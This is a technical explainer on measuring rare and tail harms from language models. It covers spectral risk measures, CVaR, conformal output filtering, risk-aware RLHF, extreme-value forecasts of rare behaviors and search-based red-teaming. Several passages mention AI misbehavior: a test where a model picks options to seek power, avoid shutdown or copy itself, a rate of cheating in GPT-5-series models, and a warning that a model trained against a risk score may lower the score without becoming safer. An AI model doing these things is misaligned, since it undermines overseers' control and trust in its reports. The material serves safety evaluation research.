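Acerbi proved that the three conditions are sufficient by showing that each spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs. A CVaR's weight function is a single step, and any weight function that never falls is a sum of such steps. Since an average of coherent measures is coherent, every spectral measure is too. The half-and-half measure mixes the CVaRs at levels 0 (the mean) and 0.99. The straight line φ(u) = 2u mixes CVaRs at all levels, weighting level α in proportion to 1 − α.

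Kusuoka's theorem extends this to every coherent measure that depends only on the harm distribution. Apart from a mild continuity condition, which *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) calls nonrestrictive, each of them has the form

ρ(X) = the maximum over μ in a fixed set of ∫ CVaR_α(X) dμ(α),

where each μ is a way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the levels α. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) describes this as a worst-case mixture. If the set contains a single mixture, the measure is spectral, and the spectral measures are also exactly the ones that add up for harms that rise and fall together (comonotonic additivity). With two mixtures, say the half-and-half measure and CVaR at 0.9, the measure is the larger of the two values. Model A would score 0.8, from CVaR, and Model B 2.525, from the mixture.

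The theorem also extends an earlier result about sparse harm. For levels α up to 0.92, each model's CVaR is its mean divided by 1 − α. Any mixture of CVaRs at those levels therefore multiplies both means by the same number, as does the largest of several such mixtures. A coherent, law-invariant measure can therefore rank Models A and B differently from the mean only if it gives some weight to levels above 0.92.

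### What lies outside

Some sensible measures are not spectral. Two examples from the discussion of the axioms are the mean plus semi-deviation and the largest average over three user populations.

*Expectiles* are another coherent exception. The expectile at level 0.95 is the number e for which the average excess of scores above e, times 0.95, equals the average shortfall of scores below e, times 0.05. At level 0.5 the two sides have equal weight and e is the mean. For Model A the equation is 0.95 × 0.08 × (1 − e) = 0.05 × 0.92 × e, which gives e = 0.62. For Model B, e is 0.93. Expectiles are coherent at levels of 0.5 and above. They are also elicitable, so a tester can score competing forecasts of them, which isn't possible for CVaR alone.

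Expectiles fail comonotonic additivity. Suppose one assistant does harm 1 on 8 percent of prompts and a second does harm 1 on 1 percent, all among the first assistant's 8 percent. Their expectiles at 0.95 are 0.62 and 0.16, which sum to 0.78, but the expectile of the total harm is 0.70. The measure shows a diversification benefit even though the second assistant fails only where the first one does.

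The entropic measure is convex but not positively homogeneous. It is outside the distortion family because its weights depend on the size of the scores, while spectral weights depend only on their rank.

### Capping a spectral measure with a filter

A spectral measure computed from a test sample is only an estimate, so a developer who wants to keep the true value below a limit needs a margin for error. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) obtained this margin by replacing every quantile with an upper confidence bound. If the true quantiles are all below their bounds, any weighted average of the quantiles is below the same weighted average of the bounds. One set of bounds therefore covers the mean, VaR, CVaR and every other spectrum, including ones the developer chooses later.

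This requires a large margin. In the simplest version, with 200 scored outputs and 95 percent confidence, the bound for the quantile at level p is the observed quantile at about p + 0.096. Above level 0.904 there is no such quantile, so the bound is the highest score on the scale. The bound on CVaR at 0.95 is therefore also the highest score, whatever the outputs were. Snell and colleagues designed a tighter bound that concentrates its precision on the tail.

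*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before each user's message. In its example, a company pairs each of five instructions with each of five sample exchanges, making 25 combinations. The company wants to be 95 percent sure that at least 92.5 percent of outputs have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method keeps only the combinations whose upper bound meets the limit, which may be none of them, and the company picks the most helpful of any that remain.

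In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues filtered a model's outputs without changing the model or its prompt. Conformal methods calibrate a system on a set of scored examples without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Human ratings are the standard for harm, but people can't rate every output as it is produced, so the filter relies on an automatic score.

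1. For each of n prompts, sample many answers from the model and have people rate them all.
2. For a trial threshold λ, keep only the answers whose automatic score is below λ. The prompt's harm is the worst human rating among the answers kept, or 0 if none remain, since the system then declines to answer. Raising λ can only increase this harm.
3. Sort the n harms and take their weighted average according to the chosen spectrum. Statisticians call such an average of sorted values an *L-statistic*.
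4. Add a margin of 1.645 estimated standard errors, for 95 percent confidence.
5. Raise λ from the bottom of its range and stop before the total first exceeds the limit.

The standard error of CVaR is the standard deviation of the scores, after raising every score below the VaR to the VaR, divided by (1 − α)√n. For the ten invented outputs at level 0.8, the CVaR is 6.5 with a standard error of 4.5. The upper bound is 13.9, which is higher than the worst output's score, so ten outputs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

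With a probability of at least 95 percent over the choice of calibration prompts, the risk stays under the limit whichever of the kept answers the system gives. This guarantee holds however much the automatic score disagrees with people, but a poor score requires a stricter threshold, so the system rejects more answers before it finds an acceptable one.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset for studying toxic text, with 40 answers to each from LLaMA 2 7B. They used scores from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, in place of human ratings, and took the automatic score from copies of Detoxify they had retrained on skewed data. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the copy. They controlled VaR and CVaR at levels 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with limits from 0.15 to 0.35, calibrating on 60 percent of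 the prompts and testing on the rest.

The realized CVaR stayed under the limit on average for the new method and for two versions of the older bounds. The new method came closest to the limit and needed the fewest samples per accepted answer. Its advantage grew with the level. A better automatic score reduced the number of samples further.

The experiment leaves several gaps. A classifier rates more consistently than a group of people, and toxicity is a narrow kind of harm. Level 0.9 covers the worst tenth of prompts, which is far from one-in-a-thousand harms. The guarantee holds only for prompts from the same population as the calibration prompts, and only for answers in each prompt's candidate set. However, the deployment procedure that Chen and colleagues recommend keeps sampling until an answer passes the filter. When every candidate for a prompt failed, calibration recorded a refusal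 with harm 0, but the deployed system would go on to produce an answer that calibration didn't account for. An operator can close this gap by refusing after a fixed number of tries.

Another limit is that the paper claims a finite-sample guarantee in its introduction, but its main theorem holds only as the number of calibration prompts goes to infinity. The theorem also assumes that harm varies continuously. For Model B, for example, a calibration set of 500 outputs has a 61 percent chance of containing no harmful one. The estimate and the standard error would then both be 0, and the method would certify any limit above 0, although the true CVaR at 0.95 is 1.

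Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the method of Chen and colleagues on small samples. With 200 calibration examples and a 90 percent confidence target, it kept CVaR at level 0.8 under the limit in only about 84 percent of 1,000 trials. The older bounds succeeded every time but were far too conservative. Shi and colleagues' proposed replacement succeeded in 92.5 to 95.9 percent of trials and came much closer to the limit than the older bounds.

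The method of Shi and colleagues uses the n sorted calibration scores to divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If m new scores come from the same distribution and there are no ties, every possible set of counts across the intervals is equally likely. With two calibration scores and two new ones, there are six possible sets, each with probability 1/6. The method treats each new score as if it were at the top of its interval, computes the risk measure for every set of counts (or a random sample of them), and takes the 90th percentile of the results as its bound. The top of the highest interval is the maximum of the scale, so 200 harmless calibration outputs give a bound above 0, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues gives 0. Shi and colleagues tested their method on medical images, photographs and emotion labels, but not on harm from language models.

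Other researchers limit the average risk over repeated calibrations, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping the risk under the limit in 90 or 95 percent of them. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) did this for CVaR and left distortion measures to future work. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, extended it to spectral measures for simulated vehicles avoiding obstacles. They rewrite the measure as an ordinary average in which each score is multiplied by the weight at its rank, φ(F(X)). The formula requires scores without ties. For Model A at level 0.95 it gives 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 instead of 1, because all the tied outputs receive the weight of the highest-ranked one. With harm scores of 0 or more, ties can only make the result too high, so the error is on the cautious side.

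### Training against a spectrum

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the model itself instead of filtering. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a second learned score for harm and limits its average. Chittepu and colleagues instead compared the trained model's harm quantiles with those of the starting model, weighted the improvements by a spectrum, and required the weighted sum to reach a target of 10.

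The sum includes only the quantiles that improved, so meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that the spectral measure falls by 10. With CVaR weights at level 0.9, a model that lowered harm by 12 at every quantile between 0.9 and 0.99 would pass with 10.8, however much worse its worst 1 percent had become. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the measure falls by the full target when no quantile gets worse, and say that such worsening typically shrinks towards zero late in training.

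A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained three times with each spectrum. The table gives the average share of its answers that the learned harm score classified as safe.

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF (limit on the average) | 93% |
| Equal weights | 92% |
| VaR at 0.9 | 88% |
| Weight 2u | 94% |
| Wang, power and exponential weights | 96% |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 97% |

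VaR's results varied by about 10 points between runs, and its poor performance fits the earlier finding that it is a fragile target for optimization. The CVaR model had less harm in its tail than the Safe RLHF model but more on average, so each method did best on the quantity it was trained to reduce. The CVaR model's answers were also less helpful than Safe RLHF's, according to the learned preference score. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6 percent of comparisons, more harmful in 24.9 percent, and tied in the rest. That 3.7-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

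The power and exponential spectra are milder than their names suggest. The power weight in this experiment is 3u², which makes the measure the expected worst score among three random outputs, and no output gets more than three times the weight it has in the mean. The exponential weight peaks at about 3.2. Under either measure, Model B would still look safer than Model A, as it does under the mean.

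The formula that Chittepu and colleagues print for the Wang weight is also wrong. It uses the distorted probability where it should use the slope, and its weights sum to 2.85 instead of 1. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the worst output gets only 1.45 times the average weight, whereas its weight in the formula that Eom and Ersal use grows without limit. The Wang run's reported improvement over the starting model is about three times as large as that of the power and exponential runs, which suggests that the experiment used the printed formula. If so, the Wang run's 96 percent result is for a measure close to the mean.

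All these models have a level of risk aversion fixed during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that accepts the CVaR level as an input, so an operator can ask for more caution in a medical service than in a creative writing tool. Each training step draws a level at random, and a small extra network predicts the tail threshold (t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula) for that prompt and level. The level also controls how the model blends several sets of adjustments to its parameters, which worked more reliably than stating the level in the prompt.

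In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each level. If the model ignored the level, the training objective would be an average of CVaRs over the levels drawn, which is a spectral measure. Because the model can answer differently at each level, it can do better at every level than a model that ignores it. The tail in this objective consists of the answers with the lowest preference scores for each prompt, which can include unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones.

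## Worst-case scores

The steepest possible weighting puts all the weight on the most harmful output. People who report a model's "worst case" may mean the highest harm the model could do, the highest score in a sample, or the highest score found by a deliberate search. Only the first is a property of the harm distribution alone.

The *highest possible harm* is the smallest score that outputs exceed with probability zero. It is also called the essential supremum and equals VaR at level 1. It is 1 for Model A and 50 for Model B, and it does not depend on the number of outputs tested.

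The *worst-of-n score* is the highest score among n sampled outputs. It varies from sample to sample and tends to grow with n. In a test of 100 outputs, Model B's worst score is 0 with probability 0.999^100, about 90 percent, and 50 otherwise. Model A's worst score is almost always 1.

A *search score* is the highest harm that someone finds by looking for failures, for instance by rewording a request until the model complies. It depends on the searcher's method, budget and skill.

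The highest possible harm, or essential supremum, is nearly useless for comparing language models. A model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so any text can occur unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens. Nearly every model's highest possible harm is then the top of the judge's scale. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would answer one of their harmful requests harmfully with a probability of 5 in a trillion, or about once in 200 days at a billion attempts a day. The essential supremum is the same for this request as for one that always gets a harmful answer. A small search can also change the result. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the request, the one most likely to get a harmful answer had an estimated probability of 0.0015.

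### The expected worst of n outputs

The average of the worst-of-n score over all possible samples is a risk measure, and a coherent one. The worst of n independent outputs scores at most x only if all n of them do, so

P(worst score ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

If s is the share of outputs that score above x, the worst score exceeds x with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. The expected worst score is the area under these probabilities. It is therefore a distortion measure with g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)^n, and the slope of g at s = 1 − u gives the weight on the quantile at level u:

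φ(u) = n × u^(n − 1).

This weight is never negative, never falls as u rises, and integrates to 1, which are the three conditions for a coherent spectral measure. At n = 1 the measure is the mean. At n = 2 the weight is 2u, which gave 2.69 for the ten invented outputs.

*On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR* (Sun and Yao, 2017) proves coherence without using spectra, by applying the subadditivity of the maximum to each sample. It also expresses the measure as a mixture of CVaRs, with weight n(n − 1)(1 − α)α^(n − 2) on level α. For n = 100, the weight peaks near α = 0.99.

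The expected worst score among n outputs is never higher than CVaR at level 1 − 1/n. Neither measure gives any output more than n times its ordinary weight, and CVaR is the largest weighted average possible under that cap. When n is large, the worst-of-n measure puts only about 63 percent of its weight on the worst 1/n of outputs and the rest on less harmful ones.

For the two models, the expected scores are 1 − 0.92^n and 50 × (1 − 0.999^n).

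| Outputs sampled (n) | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.08 | 0.05 | B |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.50 | B |
| 13 | 0.66 | 0.65 | B |
| 14 | 0.69 | 0.70 | A |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.8 | A |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 31.6 | A |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 50.0 | A |

The ranking changes between 13 and 14 outputs. Worst-of-n scores are therefore comparable only at equal n. The expected scores for 1,000 outputs from Model A and 10 from Model B are 1 and 0.50, so a developer who compared them might pick Model B, although Model A has the lower expected score at any equal n above 13.

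Unequal sample sizes also penalize careful testers, because adding outputs to a test can raise its highest score but never lower it. A tester with a larger sample for one model can correct for this by drawing many random subsets of the smaller size and averaging their worst scores. Averaging also reduces noise. The highest score in a single test of 1,000 outputs from Model B is 0 in 37 percent of tests and 50 in the rest, so it never equals its expected value of 31.6.

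### Forecasting a maximum that no test has reached

A service may produce millions of outputs a day, while a test covers thousands, so a developer has to extrapolate to estimate the service's worst-of-n score. Harm scores alone often provide no basis for doing this. For example, extrapolating from Model B's hundred zeros would only predict more zeros.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by scoring queries instead of outputs. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.001 even if every tested answer was harmless, and that number can serve as a warning. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to build three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. In the last column below,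 each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.00001.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries | 0.00001 |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold | 0 at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Aggregate risk | The probability that at least one of the n queries produces the behavior when each gets one answer | 63% |

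Worst-query risk is a worst-of-n score in which each query counts once and the score is a probability. None of the three measures includes severity, because each is based only on whether the behavior occurs.

The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve, and a similar result holds for the highest draw. Fisher and Tippett established, and Gnedenko later formalized, that under mild conditions the suitably rescaled maximum tends towards one family of distributions. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, gives the formula:

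G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)).

The parameter γ describes the tail of the original distribution. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme values keep growing quickly. If γ is negative, the tail has an upper limit. As γ approaches 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, which describes tails that thin out roughly exponentially.

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case for a transformed score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is then nearly linear in ψ in the upper tail. They fit the line ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, then solve for the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

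In terms of p, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then −log10 p falls from 3 to 2, a factor of 1.5. The forecast for one query in 10,000 is 2/1.5 = 1.33, or a probability of 0.046, and for one in 100,000 it is 1.33/1.5 = 0.89, or a probability of 0.13. So if the riskiest of 1,000 test queries gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 will do so more than once in ten tries.

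### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 hazardous substances, all asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. Evaluation sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The log-normal baseline fitted a bell curve to all the ψ scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

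| Forecast of worst-query risk | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

The line method came within one order of magnitude of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. This standard is loose, since a forecast of 1 percent passes if the truth is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An unbiased method would forecast too low half the time. By that measure, the line method tends to overestimate risk, while the baseline tends to underestimate it, which is the more dangerous error.

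The line method did better on behavior frequency, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, with evaluation sets of 1,000 queries and deployments of up to 500,000, its average error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, as in the example above.

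Most of these results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute, instead of the probability of any harmful answer, which takes many samples per query to estimate. This shortcut misses every other phrasing of the same information. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed an elicitation probability of 0.5 in 75 percent of cases.

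A further experiment simulated ordinary users instead of hostile ones. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the evaluation set has made the model prefer the bad option, and in those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over ten questions at a time.

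The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same population as evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, and expect larger extrapolations to work too. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Later tests of the method

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They split 7,725 reworded harmful requests at random and used 30 percent to predict the worst-query risk of the rest. The predictions closely matched the results, but the test was easy because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample used for prediction and contained rewordings of many of the same requests.

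Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test. They used 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, with no steady trend in model size. These factors come from evaluation sets of only 44 prompts and the deployment size at which each model's forecast was least accurate, so they show how badly the method can fail rather than its usual error.

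Schwarzer and Niekum trace the failures to two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight beyond the tested range. The line runs too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The second is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million reliably defeats a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts cannot predict failures from this separate, rarer kind.

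Even with a perfectly straight tail, a line through the ten highest scores tends to forecast too high, which is consistent with the cautious bias that Jones and colleagues found. On a similar offensive-word score for Qwen3-0.6B, with deployments ten times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Because the direction of the error changed with the size of the evaluation set, a developer can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

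Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until the forecast matches the model's worst scores. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, gentler fine-tuning that barely altered the model cut the error by a factor of about 3. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

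Checking the shape of the tail first takes a lot of data, according to Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou fitted tails to the toxicity scores of four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change its tail shape (the γ above) by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The tails also looked very heavy at first, but only because the toxicity score can't exceed 1 and many bad outputs scored just below it. After a transformation that stretches out the top of the scale, γ was between −0.18 and 0.00. This gives some support to the Gumbel assumption, which Jones and colleagues also apply to a stretched scale, but two of the four tails were measurably lighter than it implies.

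### What a search can find

Instead of extrapolating, a developer can search for failures directly. If a search finds an output of harm 50 in Model B, the highest possible harm is at least 50, but the search doesn't show whether that output occurs once in a thousand answers or once in a billion. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated searching "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". Jones and colleagues add that a search can miss failures, because it may explore the wrong kind of prompt or stop too early.

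Tests that search for worst cases can reveal little about how often misbehavior occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common with a new GPT-5-series model. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction 54 percent of the time and the representative sample 92 percent. But the sample put one kind of cheating at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, and for GPT-5.4 it predicted rates no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also can't detect behaviors much rarer than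 the number of conversations allows, so searching for worst cases is still useful for those.

Eshra and colleagues designed a search that finds extreme answers and estimates how likely they are. A fixed formula turns random numbers into prompts, so every prompt has a known probability. The method tests a batch, keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, generates new prompts near them whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds 30 percent of the batch passes the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. In tests on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method induced extremely long or repetitive answers and estimated their probability with as few as 200 evaluations. But those probabilities apply to prompts made by the formula rather than by users, and they changed substantially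 when the researchers built the formula from a different model's vocabulary. The researchers present them as a common basis for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

Searching, unlike extrapolation, means deliberately causing many severe failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum point out may be dangerous in itself, even in a test. But if the threat is someone who will reword a request until it works, a search with a similar budget imitates that person better than any random sample of prompts.

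### When one failure is enough

Worst-case scores are easiest to justify for harms that don't get worse when repeated. Once a model has leaked a secret, leaking it again adds little harm. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of work by Jones and colleagues, motivates forecasting by noting that a single failure could be catastrophic. If only the worst output matters, the expected harm of a deployment equals the expected worst-of-n score, where n is the number of outputs the service will produce.

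If every victim counts, total harm matters instead, and Model B is safer because its mean is lower. For a harm that must never happen, aggregate risk is more relevant than worst-query risk, because users don't all send the most dangerous query and many queries that are each nearly safe can together make a service fail.

The main argument against worst-case scores is that they stop distinguishing between models at deployment scale. Suppose a developer makes Model B's harm ten times rarer, so that it affects 0.01 percent of outputs. The expected worst of 1,000 outputs drops from 31.6 to 4.8, but the expected worst of a million outputs stays at 50, although the new version harms a tenth as many people. Angell and colleagues found a similar ceiling in practice. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama-3.2-1B had given at least one harmful answer to 99.5 percent of the requests. A developer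 who judged models by the highest possible harm, which implies infinite aversion to risk, would have no reason to make a harm rarer unless they could make it impossible.

A maximum also depends entirely on one judgement. If a judge model mistakenly gives the top score to one harmless output in a thousand, it will make about ten such mistakes in a test of 10,000 harmless outputs, and the worst-of-n score will almost certainly be the top of the scale. The mean would rise by only a thousandth of the top score. The error is easy to catch, because a person needs to read only the few outputs with the highest scores.

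## Tails over outputs, prompts, users or days

Before calculating conditional value at risk (CVaR), a tester has to decide whether a case is one output, one prompt, one user or one day of the whole service. This choice can change which model looks safer even if no output changes.

The table gives CVaR at level 0.95 for Models A and B under five choices. In the first four rows, every prompt and every user is equally likely to get a harmful output, and failures are independent.

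| What counts as a case | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| One prompt, averaged over very many answers | 0.08 | 0.05 | B |
| One user's total over 100 outputs | 14 | 55 | A |
| The service's total over a day of one million outputs | 80,600 | 53,300 | B |
| The same daily total if Model B's failures share one trigger | 80,600 | 1,000,000 | A |

A safety report that gives "CVaR at 0.95" without naming the unit could mean any of these rows.

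### Averaging each prompt's answers

A tester who samples several answers to each prompt can take the tail over all the answers, or average each prompt's answers and take the tail over prompts. Suppose one prompt gets answers with harm scores of 0 and 10, and another gets two answers with a score of 4. The worst half of the four answers averages 7. The prompt averages are 5 and 4, so the worst half of the prompts averages 5.

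Averaging within groups, such as prompts, before taking the tail can never raise CVaR. The answers to the worst 5 percent of prompts make up 5 percent of the outputs, and their average can't exceed that of the worst 5 percent of outputs. The same is true of every law-invariant coherent measure, since each is a mixture of CVaRs or the largest of several mixtures. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (Blier-Wong and Lauzier, 2026) expresses this through the *convex order*, which places one distribution below another if it has the same mean but is less spread out. Averaging within groups moves a distribution down this order, and law-invariant coherent measures never rise when a distribution moves down it. Value at risk (VaR) can rise under averaging. If Model A gives a harmful answer to any prompt with probability 8 percent, its VaR at level 0.9 is 0 over outputs but 0.08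 over prompt averages.

How much CVaR falls when harm is averaged over the answers to each prompt depends on how the harm is spread across prompts. If 0.1 percent of prompts always trigger Model B's harm, its CVaR at 0.99 stays at 5. If every prompt triggers the harm once in a thousand answers, every prompt has a long-run average of 0.05, so the CVaR over prompts is also 0.05. Model B then looks safer than Model A at level 0.99, although its CVaR over outputs is five times as high.

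The tail over prompts is better for judging how a change of users would affect harm, since new users change only which prompts the model receives. The tail over outputs is better for measuring severity, because the harm to a person who follows one dangerous answer isn't reduced by the 999 harmless answers that other people got to the same question.

The result also depends on the number of answers per prompt. When Model B's failures are spread evenly, its CVaR at 0.99 over prompt averages is still 5 with ten answers per prompt, because fewer than 1 percent of prompts show any harm. With 100 answers it is about 0.74, and it approaches 0.05 only as the number grows very large. A tester could therefore lower the reported figure just by sampling more answers. If each prompt is scored by its worst answer instead of its average, more sampling raises the figure.

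### Users and conversations

Suppose each user receives 100 outputs and the harm to a user is the sum of their scores. Model A's users have an average total of 8, and the worst-off 5 percent average 14. Model B's users average 5, but about 9.5 percent of them get at least one output with harm 50. The worst-off 5 percent all get at least one such output and a few get two, so the CVaR is about 55. If the failures were concentrated on 0.1 percent of users, who got a harmful answer every time, the CVaR would be 100.

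Rates depend on the unit in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT treats people in distress. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly users, but 0.01 percent of messages, show signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress in conversations rather than harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. If each such sign scored 1 and everything else 0, VaR at level 0.9995 would be 0 over messages and 1 over users.

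Adding up scores also assumes that a conversation's harm is the sum of its messages' harms. OpenAI has written that signals of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, so a judge who reads one message at a time might score each one 0. OpenAI has also said that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Outputs to the same user are then not independent, and a test of single questions misses the users most at risk. For harms like these, the judge has to score whole conversations.

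### One million outputs in a day

An operator may care most about total harm. On a day with one million outputs, Model A does a total harm of about 80,000, with a standard deviation of 271. Model B's average total is 50,000. If its failures are independent, the standard deviation is

50 × √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1,580.

The total of this many independent outputs closely follows a bell curve, and the worst 5 percent of a bell curve lies on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The CVaR of the daily total at level 0.95 is therefore about 53,300 for Model B and 80,600 for Model A. At level 0.99 it is about 54,200 for Model B and 80,700 for Model A. A cautious operator would choose Model B based on daily totals at either level, but Model A based on single outputs at level 0.99, where the CVaR is 1 for Model A and 5 for Model B.

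The two operators can be equally cautious and still rank the models differently. The mean of the total grows in proportion to the number of outputs, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so almost only the mean matters at high volume, while the tail still matters at low volume. With 1,000 outputs a day, the CVaR at 0.95 is about 98 for Model A and 173 for Model B. The order reverses at around 10,000 outputs a day.

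All this depends on independence. Suppose instead that Model B's failures share one trigger, such as a faulty update, which makes every output do harm 50 on 0.1 percent of days and is absent on the rest. In the long run, 0.1 percent of outputs still have harm 50, and the average daily total is still 50,000. But the total is now 50 million on one day in a thousand and 0 on the others, so its CVaR at 0.95 is

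50,000,000 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 1,000,000.

VaR at 0.95 falls instead, from about 52,600 to 0. A developer who tested the model on an ordinary day would find no harm, no matter how many outputs they sampled.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the effect of such a trigger on an insurer with many policies. If a shared shock occurs with probability q, the variance of the average loss does not shrink to zero as the number of policies grows. It tends to

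q(1 − q) × (average loss with the shock − average loss without it)².

Model B's harm has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999 × 50² ≈ 2.5 per output, so its standard deviation is 1.58 per output. If the day's million outputs all fail together or not at all, the standard deviation of the daily total is 1.58 million, a thousand times higher than with independent failures.

If a model's outputs all fail together, its daily total is one output's harm multiplied by a million, so CVaR over outputs ranks such models correctly. The mean ranks models correctly when failures are independent and volume is high. Real services fall between these cases, and a small amount of shared failure is enough to matter. If only about 3 percent of Model B's harm came through the trigger and the rest were independent, its CVaR over days at 0.95 would match Model A's.

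### Adding harms and pooling populations

Because CVaR is subadditive and a daily total is a sum of harms, the CVaR of Model B's daily total can't exceed a million times the CVaR of one output. With the shared trigger, it equals that limit. Subadditivity doesn't apply to *pooling*, which puts outputs from different populations into one list without adding their scores.

The service described earlier, which sends each prompt at random to Model A or Model B, has a CVaR of 1.3 at level 0.95, although each model's is 1, because it pools two populations. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains that holding a share of two losses reduces variability, because one can offset the other, while throwing a die to decide which of two models applies increases it.

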